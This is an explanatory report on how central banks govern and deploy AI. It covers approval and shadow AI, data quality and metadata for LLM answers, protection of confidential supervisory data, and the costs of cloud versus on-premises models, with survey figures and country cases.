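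A team from several departments then classifies the project by how sensitive the model's training data is, along with the information it can access and the information it produces. Even a model trained only on public text would be high-risk here, because a summary of a confidential file is also confidential. Supervision is also a core task, so a cautious central bank would first try the tool on something else, such as commercial banks' published annual reports.

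The unit assesses the risks, and specialists in risk, law and security challenge its assessment. They could stop the project if the supplier kept the files, if employees without access to a file could read its summary, or if the unit had no experts with time to check the output. The BIS report also gives examples of practices a central bank could prohibit, including training generative models on sensitive information. Under such a rule, the committee could let the model summarise the files but could not let developers fine-tune it on them.

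If the project passes, the unit tests the tool. Experts might read 200 files in full, compare them with the summaries and find no serious mistakes. That result is encouraging, but a tool that gets 1.5% of summaries seriously wrong would still have about a 5% chance of achieving it. Such a tool would produce about 75 seriously wrong summaries a year.

Once the tool is in use, supervisors should treat every summary as a draft. They can catch an invented fact fairly easily if the summary links each statement to a passage in the file. Omissions are harder to catch because nothing in the summary points to them, and reading every file in full would cancel out the time saved.

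The unit could instead have an expert read one file in 20, or 250 a year. If 1% of all summaries left out something serious, that would be 50 a year. The expert would find two or three of them on average, and would have about an 8% chance of finding none. Sampling would probably reveal a problem with the tool, but it would leave most of the bad summaries uncorrected. The unit should also watch for changes in the kind of files it receives, and repeat the tests when the supplier changes the model.

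Suppose a file shows that a commercial bank's largest borrower has missed two payments, but the summary leaves this out. A supervisor reads only the summary and postpones an inspection. Two months later, a colleague opens the file and notices the missed payments.

The supervisor first reopens the case and decides whether to inspect the bank immediately. The unit reports the incident to the AI committee, which can suspend the tool during the investigation. If the investigators find that the payments were in a scanned table that the software could not read, someone has to reread every other file with a scanned table. The unit could then make the tool warn users about pages it cannot read. Risk managers would check the change, and auditors could later examine why the monitoring had missed the fault.

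Responsibility for the mistake is shared. The supervisor answers for skipping any check that the rules required, the head of the unit for the tool, the risk managers for the controls they accepted, and the committee for approving the tool. Each can blame the others, so it helps if the inventory names a single owner for every tool. The central bank cannot pass the responsibility to the supplier. A contract might entitle the bank to compensation, but the public would still blame the bank for a missed warning.

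NDTV's *World's Central Banks Are Wary Of AI, Struggling To Quit The Dollar* quotes a participant in OMFIF's survey of 10 central banks: "AI helps us see more, but decisions must remain with people." In the example, a person did decide, but human control is much more useful when the person has the time and access to check the original.

### What central banks had in place in 2024

Few central banks had a complete system like this when the IFC surveyed them in autumn 2024. Araujo and colleagues report that 5% had a published policy on AI use, 30% had an internal one, 33% were writing one, and 32% had none. If all 60 respondents answered, 21 had a finished policy.

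Since 88% used generative AI, at least 53%, or about 32 banks, must have used it without a finished AI policy, though their general rules on confidential information still applied.

Three quarters of central banks restricted the use of AI tools, and at least 40% did so without a finished policy. Some blocked certain websites or banned AI tools in restricted areas. Others allowed staff to use AI with confidential information only on separate systems, often without internet access.

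About two thirds of AI projects had started in individual business areas, and a dedicated unit managed a fifth. A chief data officer, the executive in charge of an institution's data, coordinated the rest. Governance was somewhat more centralised than the projects. Of the central banks, 39% had a central structure for AI, usually outside the IT department, while 10% had a decentralised one and 12% gave another answer.

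The text of Report 18 says more than half of the surveyed central banks had no governance structure for AI, but the chart shows 39%. Adding the 12% that answered "other" brings the total to 51%, which may explain the difference.

Privacy, cyber security and bias were the respondents' top concerns about AI, and a shortage of skills was among the main barriers to adopting it. The scores for these concerns may understate the risks that central banks knew least about, because the scale gave 1 point for "not sure", 2 for no impact and 5 for a high impact. If half of the central banks rated a risk's impact as high and the other half were not sure, the average would be 3, which means a slight impact.

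Central banks have probably finished some of the policies they were writing in 2024, but the BIS described governance initiatives as "still evolving" in the overview of its March 2026 bulletin on generative AI.

### Central control or local control

In their policy brief for SUERF, Araujo, Schmidt and colleagues say that individual units running their own AI projects can move faster, build tools that fit their work, and avoid grand plans that use up money without producing anything useful. A supervisor knows that a missed loan payment matters more than a change of office address, while a central AI team might build a tool that gives both the same space.

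The disadvantage is that units may not learn from one another. If the supervision unit finds that its tool cannot read scanned tables, the payments department may keep using the same model without knowing about the fault. Araujo, Schmidt and colleagues argue that privacy, cyber security, skills and bias are best handled across the whole institution. A leak from one unit damages the reputation of the entire central bank.

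Almost half of the projects in the 2024 survey involved at least three departments, often including IT or statistics, so they cannot belong to a single unit. Some central banks use a federated structure, in which a central body sets common rules and the units make many of the decisions within those rules.

The centre could sensibly control matters in which one unit's mistake can hurt the others, such as access to confidential data, supplier contracts and incident reports. The units could choose the tasks and judge whether a tool is useful. Supervisors were still discussing this balance in November 2026, when Central Banking's *AI ‘toys’ must be properly embedded, supervisors say* (2026) reported on the challenge of combining agility with strong data and governance structures.

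### Unapproved tools

Both central and local control depend on someone knowing that a tool exists. **Shadow AI** is the use of AI tools that an institution's IT and security departments do not know about. These tools do not appear in the inventory, nobody has assessed their risks, and an employee who gets a wrong answer from one has a good reason not to report it, because doing so would reveal that they used the tool.

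Governments face a similar problem. The World Bank's *How are governments using AI?*, published in September 2026, surveyed governments in 60 economies. It found that 44% of governments' internal AI use was by individual public servants for ad hoc tasks, such as summarising documents. About a third of governments in upper-middle-income and high-income economies described their internal use as ad hoc. In low-income economies, 58% of governments named a lack of AI policies and guidelines as an obstacle.

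Ad hoc use may still be approved, as when an employee uses a chatbot that the government pays for. But it is harder to supervise than a tool built into a formal process, and the World Bank warns of growing risks from shadow AI as access to the tools outpaces official guidance. The survey covered ministries and digital agencies rather than central banks, which may have stricter security.

Government guidelines and licences for generative AI are rare in low-income and lower-middle-income economies, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026). Public servants without a licensed tool have to choose between using a public chatbot and not using AI.

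The problem also occurs in richer countries and in the private sector. *New study claims most of us are now using unauthorized AI tools* (Hale, 2026) reports that two thirds of workers use AI tools their employers have not approved, and that workers share sensitive business and customer information with public AI. The proportion at central banks could be much lower, but even a few employees could cause a serious leak.

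Rules can also exist without the checks needed to enforce them. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* covers 36 mostly rich countries, all of which have some safeguard for government AI. Yet only 14 require a risk assessment before a system goes into use, 12 have internal review committees, and 11 audit systems afterwards. The seven central banks' risk managers recommend all three checks for central banks, but at most 11 of the 36 countries have them all for government AI.

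### Can strict approval backfire?

A slow approval process may encourage the unapproved AI use it is meant to prevent. Most AI projects in the 2024 survey lasted less than a year, so a six-month wait could be longer than the project. An economist with a report due on Friday will not wait that long for permission to use a chatbot, and can easily open one on a phone. The central bank then faces the same risk but has no record of what the economist typed.

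The surveys do not show how much unapproved use comes from strict rules, although it is plausible that some does. Ad hoc use was especially common among governments in poorer economies, and many governments in low-income economies complained of having no AI policies. Staff may turn to public tools because the rules are too slow or because there are none. An approved tool that is easy to obtain would help in both cases.

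Central banks can also match the checks to the risk. An employee translating a published speech could follow a one-page rule and read the translation before using it. For code that runs on an internal database, a manager's approval and a colleague's review might be enough. Central banks could then reserve the full assessment and the committee's time for riskier projects, like the summaries of supervisory files.

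Financial regulators have accepted this principle for the firms they oversee. Central Banking's *Singapore issues guidelines for ‘responsible use’ of AI* (2026) reports that the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank, lets financial institutions vary their approaches in proportion to their risk profiles.

The BIS report recommends classifying projects by risk and letting teams make some decisions themselves, but its suggested controls for generative AI include extra validation and authorisation "even for lower risk use cases". Extra validation is reasonable if it means, for example, that someone reads a speech translated by AI. But if a committee has to approve every translation, many employees will probably stop asking for approval.

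The risk managers suggest looking for shadow AI by analysing network traffic to the main public AI platforms, and then deciding how to deal with each use. This could show what staff need, although it would not detect a chatbot on a personal phone. If 40 economists are pasting code into a public chatbot, the bank could block the website, but it would do better to give them an approved coding assistant as well.

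Matching checks to risk works only if staff use each tool for its approved purpose. A chatbot that is low-risk when used with published speeches becomes high-risk when someone pastes in a supervisory file. Approval alone cannot prevent this, so the central bank also needs to limit which data can reach the tool.

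## Data that AI systems can use safely

Even when a central bank restricts which data an AI tool can use, the tool can misread the data it receives. Araujo and colleagues define AI-ready data as data suitable for AI systems to use, and name quality, interoperability, accessibility and compliance with law and ethics as the main dimensions. In practice, a figure on bank lending needs six properties.

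| Property | What it means for a lending figure | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Banks reported their loans correctly | The AI system repeats the error |
| Coverage | All the important lenders report | A partial total passes for the whole market |
| Consistent identifiers | Each bank has the same code in every dataset | The system counts one bank twice |
| Metadata | A description gives the figure's meaning, unit, period and source | The system mistakes millions for billions |
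| Access rights | Each user can reach only permitted data | An answer reveals one bank's loans |
| Record of origin | Staff can trace the figure to its source and version | Nobody can tell whether it is out of date |

Human analysts can often make up for gaps in a dataset's documentation. Someone who has used a lending series for years knows that it is in millions, and can phone the statistics department if a number looks odd. An LLM that isn't given the unit will often fill in a likely one.

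### One figure, from collection to answer

Suppose a country's commercial banks report that households owed them EUR 80.8 billion at the end of June 2026. Statisticians at the central bank check the banks' files, add up the loans and publish the total as 80,800, in millions of euros. They store the figure in a database under a key made up of codes, one for each characteristic of the series.

*Hit ECB data API* (2025) includes the ECB key RAI.M.FR.LMGLHH.EUR.MIR.Z, which identifies banks' margins on home loans in France. The M stands for monthly and FR for France, so a program can request data for another country by changing the country code.

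A journalist asks a chatbot how much households owe. If the chatbot can access the database, its LLM turns the question into a query, the database returns 80,800, and the LLM puts that number in a sentence. Without access, the LLM has to take a number from a web page or its training text.

A missing unit can make an answer wrong even if the number is right. If a neighbouring country publishes its total as 404, in billions of euros, an LLM given only the two numbers could report that domestic households owe 200 times as much as households in the neighbouring country, when they actually owe a fifth as much.

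A **revised value** causes a less obvious mistake. Suppose households owed EUR 80 billion at the end of March and the central bank first reports EUR 80.8 billion for June, which is growth of 1%. In September, one bank discovers that it left out EUR 1.6 billion of new loans. The central bank raises the June figure to EUR 82.4 billion and growth to 3%, but a chatbot that finds the old press release will still answer 1%. The Market Research Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025) describes a similar problem at Britain's statistical office. Two of the office's web pages gave different growth rates for early 1973, apparently because the office had revised the figures.

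With an **ambiguous label**, the LLM has to choose between two correct numbers. "Household credit in the second quarter" could mean the EUR 80.8 billion owed at the end of June or the new loans made since March. *Why the Official Statistics Community Needs StatGPT* (2025), a presentation from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), includes a case in which generative AI put government debt at 117.1% of GDP. The IMF's publication had 123.256% for gross debt and 97.594% for net debt, so the answer was wrong on either definition.

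SDMX prevents many of these mistakes by attaching standard codes to the number. The record for the lending figure could include the following:

| Item | Code | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2026-Q2 | Second quarter of 2026 |
| Unit | EUR | Euros |
| Unit multiplier | 6 | Multiply by ten to the sixth power, or one million |
| Status | P | Provisional, so a revision may follow |

Another code separates amounts owed from new loans. The central bank can make the unit compulsory, so its software rejects any figure without one. The standard takes some learning. *SDMX Chatbot* (Melm and Buffett, 2026) presents a BIS assistant that uses the SDMX documentation to answer questions.

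The codes help only if the software passes them to the LLM along with the number. The provisional code shows that a figure may be revised but does not contain the new value, so the chatbot still has to query the current database. If a statistician enters 3 instead of 6 as the multiplier, every system that follows the standard will make the figure a thousand times too small.

### How much metadata helps

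*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (Necula, 2026) measured the effect of metadata with 30 questions about seven datasets from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. The model Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a program to fetch each answer. Necula repeated every question three times under each of four conditions. An answer counted as correct only if the program ran and the dataset, filters, layout, values and unit were all right.

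| What the model received | Programs that ran | Correct answers | Wrong answers among programs that ran |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Question and name of dataset | 79% | 28% | 65% |
| The same, plus metadata | 77% | 51% | 33% |
| Metadata and up to three tries, with error messages | 100% | 77% | 23% |
| Metadata and up to three tries, without error messages | 97% | 77% | 21% |

When the metadata listed the dataset's codes and their meanings, the number of answers that failed because of wrong filters, such as the wrong population group, fell from 39 in 90 to 4.

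The extra tries mostly fixed programs that had failed to run or had broken the test's safety rules. They helped much less with programs that ran but retrieved the wrong data, because no error message appears when a program retrieves GDP at current prices instead of GDP adjusted for inflation. About a fifth of the programs that ran still gave a wrong answer without warning the user.

Some apparent AI errors came from incomplete instructions in the test. In an earlier run, Necula had not told the model exactly how to label rankings and units, and the score with metadata and error messages was 23 percentage points lower. A central bank testing a chatbot could easily make the same mistake and reject a useful tool.

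Necula named the right dataset in every question, which real users often cannot do. In *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics*, Lageweg, Goes and colleagues (2026) made models search for the data as well. They tested models on 607 questions, using 2,241 English and Dutch tables from Statistics Netherlands. The models could use a structured collection of labels, definitions and units, but had to find the relevant parts themselves.

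GPT 6, the best model in English, answered only 10% of the English questions exactly right, and Qwen 3.8, the best in Dutch, answered 5% of the Dutch questions exactly right. GPT 6 scored 0.62 out of 1 on a measure that gives credit for queries close to the correct one. The questions are hard partly because definitions vary between tables. "Green energy" includes biomass in one table and excludes it in another, and a municipality can disappear from the figures after a merger. Metadata can explain these differences, but the model has to find the explanation and apply it.

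The ECB's chatbot has an easier task. *Supporting users in seeking data on the ECB data portal*, by Petracca, De Benedictis and colleagues, reports a test of it on 525 questions. The chatbot first searches about 1,000 popular series and, if that fails, a collection of about 300,000. An LLM then fills in a fixed query template, and the database supplies the value.

For questions within its scope, the chatbot ranked the right series first 55% of the time and in its top five results 79% of the time. Whenever it found the right series, it also fetched the right value. Its errors on these questions therefore came from choosing the wrong series, so better descriptions of similar series would probably help more than a model that is better at arithmetic. The chatbot tried to answer 31 of the roughly 80 questions it should have declined.

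The ECB's results look much better than the Dutch ones partly because a top-five result counts as a success and many of the ECB's questions concern popular series. Many of the Dutch questions require sums, proportions or data from several tables. A central bank that wants a dependable chatbot soon could start with a few hundred popular series and add the rest later.

### Confidential data

Published statistics are usually totals that don't identify individual banks or borrowers, and the central bank wants as many people as possible to read them. Supervisory data concern particular banks, and may include their borrowers' debts and supervisors' doubts about how the banks are managed. If depositors learned of these doubts, they might withdraw their money and cause the failure the supervisors were trying to prevent.

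Such data can leak through careless prompts and through the way developers set up a tool. If they connect a model to a collection of files, the model may quote one that the user isn't allowed to open. If they train the model on the files, it may reproduce passages for any user, and removing one file's influence later is difficult without retraining it.

An answer can also reveal confidential data without quoting it. Suppose a user may see only totals for groups of banks. The user asks for all banks' loans to property developers, which come to EUR 20 billion, and then for the total without Bank X, which is EUR 17 billion. The user now knows that Bank X lent EUR 3 billion. Statisticians can check a fixed set of tables for such combinations before publication, but an AI agent can produce thousands of new queries in an afternoon.

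The Bank of Thailand reduced the risk by giving the LLM descriptions of its loan data instead of the loan records themselves. *Leveraging generative AI for granular credit data utilization* (Cheewaruangroj, Laobundit and colleagues, 2026) describes how examiners query the data, which cover more than 25 million loan accounts a month and have over 1,000 fields. An examiner asks a question in ordinary language, and a group of AI agents uses the field descriptions to write a database query. The examiner then runs the query in the bank's own data portal.

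In tests, the agents found an average of 74% of the fields needed for a question, compared with 65% for a single agent. They wrote valid queries 97% of the time, but "valid" means only that the code would run. Eight users rated the queries' usefulness at an average of 4.0 out of 7, the neutral midpoint. The design protects the records better than it answers the questions, although the model, GPT-4o mini, is now old and a newer one would probably do better.

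Even this design leaves some confidential information exposed. A user may name a bank under investigation in a question, and the system logs every question along with the user's identity. The logs therefore need the same protection as supervisory files.

Central banks can combine several other safeguards:

- **Access control** limits what each person can retrieve. Portugal's central bank combines access rights that depend on the user and purpose with pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes, Araujo and colleagues report. The software has to check these rights before a passage reaches the LLM, since an instruction to the LLM to keep secrets may fail.
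- **Anonymisation** removes details that identify a person or firm. It works poorly for large banks, because anyone who knows the market can recognise "Bank 17" if it holds 40% of the country's mortgages.
- **Encryption** can allow calculations on data that nobody can read. A project at the Bank of Italy runs regressions on data from institutions that hold different facts about the same people. The method needs a lot of computing power, and a version of it proved impractical in Project Aurora.
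- **Synthetic data** imitate the patterns in real records. The Bank of Canada used an artificial version of its payments data to train AI agents, but work by Türkiye's central bank and Istanbul Technical University showed that some synthetic data reproduce the original poorly. Very faithful data can have the opposite fault and reveal real customers.
- **Separate environments** keep confidential work away from the internet, often on the bank's own computers. They do not stop an authorised employee from copying an answer into an email, and staff may have to wait longer for new models.

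Malaysia's central bank scores synthetic data on statistical similarity, usefulness for machine learning and disclosure risk, and combines the results into one number. A combined score makes methods easy to compare, but it could let high accuracy offset a serious privacy risk. It would be safer to set a maximum disclosure risk first and then choose the most accurate data within that limit.

### Collecting data or buying it

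A central bank can often require banks to report data, and it can also buy data from companies that process card payments, track property prices or compile company accounts. Collecting the data itself lets it set definitions and correct mistakes. But it may take years to design a new report and get every bank to complete it, while a supplier may be able to provide daily figures within about a week. New reports also impose costs on the banks.

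Purchased data are riskier when the supplier's coverage changes. Suppose a company processes 30% of a country's card payments and then signs up enough new shops to reach 36%. Spending in its data rises by 20% even if total card spending in the country is unchanged. A machine learning model trained on the series could then overestimate economic growth.

A data licence written for human analysts may forbid the central bank from training a model on the data or passing extracts to an AI provider. The supplier may also raise its price, change its methods or stop the service after the central bank has built forecasts that depend on the data.

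Central banks have good reason to collect the figures their legal duties depend on themselves, and to buy data mainly for speed or detail. When buying data, they should negotiate terms for AI use before signing, ask for notice of changes in method, and keep a dated copy of every delivery. Without these copies, staff cannot tell whether a forecast changed because of the economy or because the supplier revised its past data.

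### When other people's AI systems quote the figures

A central bank cannot choose which chatbots the public uses to look up its statistics. In the IMF paper *StatGPT*, Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026) tested how well such tools retrieve official figures. According to Conversable Economist's *StatGPT* (2026), they asked ChatGPT for growth rates in seven large economies from 2018 to 2025, using the latest edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*.

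ChatGPT was right 34% of the time when given the request ten times in one conversation, and 17% of the time when given it in ten separate conversations. When given the publication itself and asked five times, it was right only 14% of the time. The number of trials is small, and current chatbots may well do better on such a simple table. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a chatbot will read an uploaded report correctly.

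On 4 and 5 June 2025, the Market Research Society asked several AI tools for Britain's quarterly growth rates in 1973. Google's Gemini got all four right, but Google's search summary gave 9.6% for the first quarter instead of 4.9%. Microsoft's Copilot was wrong the first time and right when asked the same question again. One question is not enough to rank the products, but the test shows that a user who repeats a question may get a different figure for the same official statistic.

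An AI system can give a correct figure without the context needed to interpret it. The OECD's *Protecting data quality in the AI era of official statistics* (2026) warns that an AI answer may omit the period, the notes on revisions or the institution that produced the figure. It cites an experiment in which Thelwall and colleagues asked ChatGPT to assess 217 retracted research articles, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction. Articles differ from statistics, but a chatbot could similarly cite a lending series without mentioning that it had been discontinued.

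Tebrake and colleagues propose that AI systems write queries to official databases instead of generating the numbers themselves. Their tool, StatGPT, works this way, and they say it retrieves the exact published figure "every time". This prevents invented numbers, but the system may still retrieve the wrong figure for the question. The ECB chatbot's first choice of series, for example, was often wrong.

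AI companies could do more to direct statistical questions to official sources, but in practice much of the work falls to the statistics' publishers, as Data Stewards' *StatGPT and the Fourth Wave of Open Data* observes. Araujo, Bruno and colleagues recommend rich metadata, common standards, permanent identifiers and clear citation rules. They also suggest the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to databases and other tools. India's statistical office already offers such a connection. MCP can accidentally expose restricted data, so a central bank would be wise to connect the public service to a database of published figures only.

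The organisations that sponsor SDMX, including the BIS, have jointly committed to making official statistics readable by AI. They are also investigating a "Global Trusted Data Commons", a shared source of official data for AI systems. Until such a service exists, a central bank can ask the main chatbots the same 50 questions every month and trace the wrong answers to their sources. If several come from an old press release, the bank can add a prominent revision notice and a link to the current series to that release.

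## Computing power and the choice of models

A central bank that wants to use an LLM to read confidential files has to decide which model to use and where to run it. The two choices are linked because developers offer many of the most capable models only as a service that runs on computers outside the bank.

### Where a model runs and which model it is

A **cloud** service lets customers use a provider's computers over the internet and pay for what they use. At one extreme, the provider runs everything and the central bank's staff log in to a finished application. At the other, the bank rents computing power and maintains its own software on it. The bank can instead run the model **on-premises**, on its own computers.

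The developer of a **closed model** keeps its parameters private, so customers can only send prompts and receive answers. Anyone can download the parameters of an **open-weight model** and run it on their own machines. A **small language model** has far fewer parameters than an LLM. Developers can make one by removing parts of a larger model, or by training a small model to imitate a larger one's answers. Araujo and colleagues point out in the March 2026 bulletin that a central bank can fine-tune a small model on its own computers, which reduces the risk of leaks and the bank's dependence on suppliers.

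A model's size largely determines what hardware it needs. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes of memory and needs expensive graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI calculations. One with 3 billion parameters takes up 6 gigabytes and can run on a good laptop. Training a large model from scratch needs far more computing power than running one, so central banks can save most of the cost by starting from a model that someone else has trained.

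| Option | Confidentiality | Capability | Cost | Updates | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model in the cloud | Prompts leave the bank | Usually the highest | Pay per use | Fast, but the supplier decides when | High |
| Open-weight model in the cloud | Prompts leave the bank | Often high | Pay per use | The bank can choose the version | Moderate, since the bank can move the model elsewhere |
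| Supplier's model installed on-premises | Prompts stay inside | Varies with the supplier | High fixed cost | The supplier and the bank have to arrange them | High |
| Open-weight model on-premises | Prompts stay inside | Limited by the bank's machines | High fixed cost | The bank installs them | Lower, though the bank still has to buy GPUs |
| Small adapted model on-premises | Prompts stay inside | Good at its own task, weaker elsewhere | Low | The bank retrains the model | Lowest |

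Cloud contracts can forbid a provider from keeping or reusing a central bank's prompts, but they offer less protection if the data are stored in another country whose courts or government demand access. In Report 18, Araujo and colleagues list these legal and geopolitical risks among the drawbacks of the cloud, along with the market power of a few large providers.

A central bank can make different choices for different tasks. A small model could sort incoming documents on the bank's own machines, while a large one in the cloud could help economists with published research. The Bank of Thailand's query tool uses a closed model to work with confidential loan data, which is possible because the model receives only descriptions of the data.

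### What central banks used in 2024

In the IFC's 2024 survey, 35% of central banks used the cloud in their regular business, 39% were only testing it, and 26% did not allow it. More than 40% preferred to run AI and machine learning on-premises, the most popular arrangement.

The survey also asked about models, using the term "open source", which strictly means that anyone may use, study, modify and share a system. Some open-weight models do not meet this standard because their licences restrict how they can be used.

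| Models used | Share of central banks |
|---|---:|
| Both open source and closed | 63% |
| Only closed | 14% |
| Only open source | 14% |
| None | 9% |

Some respondents probably skipped this question, because no whole number of banks out of 60 rounds to 14%. The figures for this question and for the cloud would both fit 57 replies.

According to Report 18, central banks tend to favour open source models, mainly because they cost less and reduce dependence on suppliers. But equal shares of banks used open source and closed models (77% each). Open source models also need not be powerful. One of the report's examples is BERT, a language model from 2018 that is small enough to run on an ordinary computer. A bank that used BERT to measure the tone of news articles could accurately report using open source AI even if it owned no GPUs.

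Central banks agreed much more on programming languages. Of their AI applications, 73% used Python alone and another 16% used Python with R, a language popular with statisticians. Both languages are free and open source, so a central bank can move most of its code from the cloud to its own machines without buying new software licences.

Most respondents were spending less than 5% of their budget on AI and machine learning in 2024, but almost half planned to spend at least that much within three years. Araujo and colleagues thought the expected cost of running new applications might be one reason for these plans, but they also expected computing to become cheaper.

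Models and prices have changed a lot since that survey. The March 2026 bulletin by the BIS and its co-authors has a separate section on small models, which it describes as cheaper versions of LLMs for specific tasks. It still lists the cloud, data protection and computing power among the difficult trade-offs.

### When own machines cost less

AI companies usually charge for language models by the **token**, a short piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. A central bank can use the price per token to work out how much it would have to use a model before running it on its own machines became cheaper than using the cloud.

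Let F be the yearly fixed cost of the machines, v the running cost per million tokens, mostly for electricity, and p the cloud price per million tokens. Processing Q million tokens a year costs F + vQ on the bank's own machines and pQ in the cloud. The two are equal when

Q = F / (p − v)

If the machines cost $600,000 a year, running them costs $1 per million tokens, and the cloud price is $5 per million, then Q = 600,000 / (5 − 1) = 150,000 million, or 150 billion tokens a year.

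| Tokens a year | Cloud | Own machines |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 billion | $250,000 | $650,000 |
| 150 billion | $750,000 | $750,000 |
| 300 billion | $1,500,000 | $900,000 |

For a central bank with 3,000 employees, the break-even point of 150 billion tokens a year is about 227,000 per person per working day, which is more text than in most novels. Staff who ask a chatbot a few questions a day will use far less. AI agents could use that much, because they reread files and check their own work many times. Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) estimate in *A Mythos moment?*, a BIS bulletin on cyber risk, that an AI system uses about 100 million tokens to carry out one full cyber attack. If legitimate tasks of similar length used as many, the bank would reach the break-even point with 1,500 of them a year.

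The result depends heavily on the cloud price. Aldasoro and colleagues give the cost of such an attack with several models at July 2026 prices, which implies a price per million tokens for each model. The break-even points below use the same hypothetical machines as before.

| Cloud model | Price per million tokens | Break-even point |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Mythos Preview | $50–100 | 6–12 billion tokens a year |
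| Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 or GPT-5.5 | About $10–20 | 32–67 billion tokens a year |
| Cheaper models such as Grok or DeepSeek | $0.50–1 | None |

A central bank cannot download the models in the first two rows. Although those rows seem to favour buying machines, they compare a strong model in the cloud with a weaker one in the bank's own data centre. A fairer comparison uses the same open-weight model in both places, and cloud prices for such models can be very low. At $1 or less, the cloud would cost no more than the electricity and upkeep of the bank's own machines in this example. Even if the running cost were only $0.20, the bank would need to process at least 750 billion tokens a year to break even at those prices. Confidentiality is therefore usually a better reason than cost to run an open-weight model on-premises.

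The formula leaves out several costs, most of which make own machines less attractive:

- **Staff.** Two engineers at $150,000 each would raise the fixed cost to $900,000 and the break-even point to 225 billion tokens.
- **Security.** The bank has to protect and update the machines. A second set in another building, in case of a fire or power cut, could double the fixed cost.
- **Idle capacity.** Machines that can process 200 billion tokens a year by running day and night can process only about 46 billion during office hours, far below the break-even point. Overnight jobs, such as classifying news articles, would help to fill the gap.
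- **Differences in quality.** If a weaker model causes 1,000 extra hours of checking at $80 an hour, it costs the bank another $80,000.

The cloud has hidden costs too, such as legal work on contracts. But its users benefit immediately when prices fall, while a central bank that has bought machines has already spent the money. If the cloud price fell from $5 to $3, the break-even point would double to 300 billion tokens.

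Central banks could also share machines. Five banks that each use 40 billion tokens a year would together pass the 150 billion mark. In its 2025 paper for the G20, the BIS recommends collaboration partly because it can reduce the demands on each bank's IT infrastructure. But a shared data centre would put each bank's prompts on machines the bank does not fully control, so sharing would suit work on published data better than supervision.

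Choosing a smaller model can save far more than moving a large one, as Project Spectrum showed with its cheap product classifier.

### Choices in Korea, Romania and Germany

The Bank of Korea launched an AI system called BOKI (Bank of Korea Intelligence) on 21 January 2026. Naver, a Korean internet company, supplied cloud infrastructure and its language model HyperCLOVA X (The Korea Times, 2026), and the bank developed the applications for finance and economics (MLex, *Bank of Korea becomes world's first central bank to develop own AI*, 2026). The system runs entirely on the bank's internal network. The Asia Business Daily's *Bank of Korea Specialized AI to Be Introduced in Second Half* describes the plan to install the cloud equipment in the bank's own data centre and train the model there on the bank's data.

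This arrangement keeps confidential prompts inside the bank but leaves it dependent on Naver for the underlying model. The Bank of Korea accepted this partly for national policy reasons. In his *New Year Speech* to staff, Governor Rhee (2026) said he hoped the system would help develop Korea's AI industry and that Korean "sovereign AI" could compete with foreign technology. These may be good reasons for a country to support a domestic supplier, but they do not show that its model is the best for a central bank.

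Besides working on the model, the Bank of Korea had to change its internal network, which it had kept physically separate for security. This separation made AI tools harder to use. The Asia Business Daily's *"Compare with Past Policies" on Tablets from Anywhere* describes a pilot project to replace it with smaller security zones, each with its own checks. Rhee planned to finish connecting the networks by March 2026, about two months after the launch.

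Jungphil Park, the bank's digital innovation chief, expects BOKI to pay for itself within five years, according to Central Banking's *Inside the BoK’s homegrown AI system, Boki*. Whether it does probably depends on how much staff time the system saves as well as on the price of tokens.

Korean officials describe BOKI as the first in-house AI model at any central bank, according to The Star's *BoK becomes first central bank to use in-house AI* (2026). Whether that is true depends on what counts as in-house AI. A survey found that many central banks already preferred to run AI on-premises in 2024, but its question covered older machine learning methods as well as language models.

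The National Bank of Romania, by contrast, used OpenAI's ChatGPT for a less sensitive task. Araujo and colleagues report in the March 2026 bulletin that the bank built an index of the tone of financial news with ChatGPT and a second model that specialises in financial and monetary policy statements. Published news is not confidential, so the bank had little reason to keep the articles from a cloud provider. Adding a specialised model makes sense because the same word can have a different tone in finance. "Rates fell" may be good news for a borrower and bad news for a saver, and a general model may not score it from the point of view the index should reflect.

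Germany's Bundesbank developed an internal tool that uses LLMs to help staff sort documents into categories. It uses repeated random samples of the data, which lowers the cost of computing and analysis. Sorting documents is narrow and repetitive, so it is a good candidate for a small adapted model. Staff can label a few hundred documents themselves, check a small and a large model against those labels, and keep the small one if it does almost as well.

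### Models that change faster than contracts

Newer models came out several times during the 18 months it took to develop BOKI. Araujo and colleagues warn in the bulletin that keeping up with AI can be cumbersome and can distract central banks from their usual long-term planning.

Replacing a model can change a central bank's results even when nothing has changed in the economy. For example, an index of the tone of economic news might stand at 50 in June and 54 in July, after the supplier has switched to a new version of its model. Economists could run the new version on June's articles. If it gives 53, three of the four points probably come from the new model and one from the news.

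The economists can make this comparison for a published index only if they kept the articles and the old results. They also need access to both versions at once to test them on other texts. A contract for a closed model should therefore require the supplier to give notice before withdrawing a version and to keep the old version available alongside the new one for a few months.

An open-weight model is easier to preserve, since a central bank can store the file and rerun an old analysis years later. This is valuable for official statistics, where users expect figures from different years to be comparable. But the stored model will fall behind newer ones, and the bank still has to update the software that runs it.

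Slow approval makes the problem worse. If a supplier supports each version for 18 months and the central bank takes six months to test and approve it, staff can use it for a year. If approval takes 12 months, they have only six. A bank can shorten the process by running the same test questions, with answers that experts have checked, on every new version. Staff then need to investigate only the answers that changed. They should keep some questions secret from suppliers, who could otherwise tune their models to the test.

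Procurement rules can cause similar delays. A central bank that invites bids for a named model in January may receive an outdated one in December. It could instead set a minimum score on its own test and let the supplier offer any model that reaches it. Report 18 recommends modular systems, which let a bank combine parts from several suppliers. If the database, access controls and user interface are separate from the model, the bank can replace the model without rebuilding the rest.

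Some new models are not worth installing. For example, a tool that sorts documents correctly 98% of the time may not need an upgrade, especially if testing the replacement would take longer than correcting the remaining mistakes.

### Cyber risks from the most capable models

Central banks' confidential data and payment systems make them an attractive target for hackers. The most capable AI models can find weaknesses in software much faster than people can, whether the user wants to attack a system or protect it.

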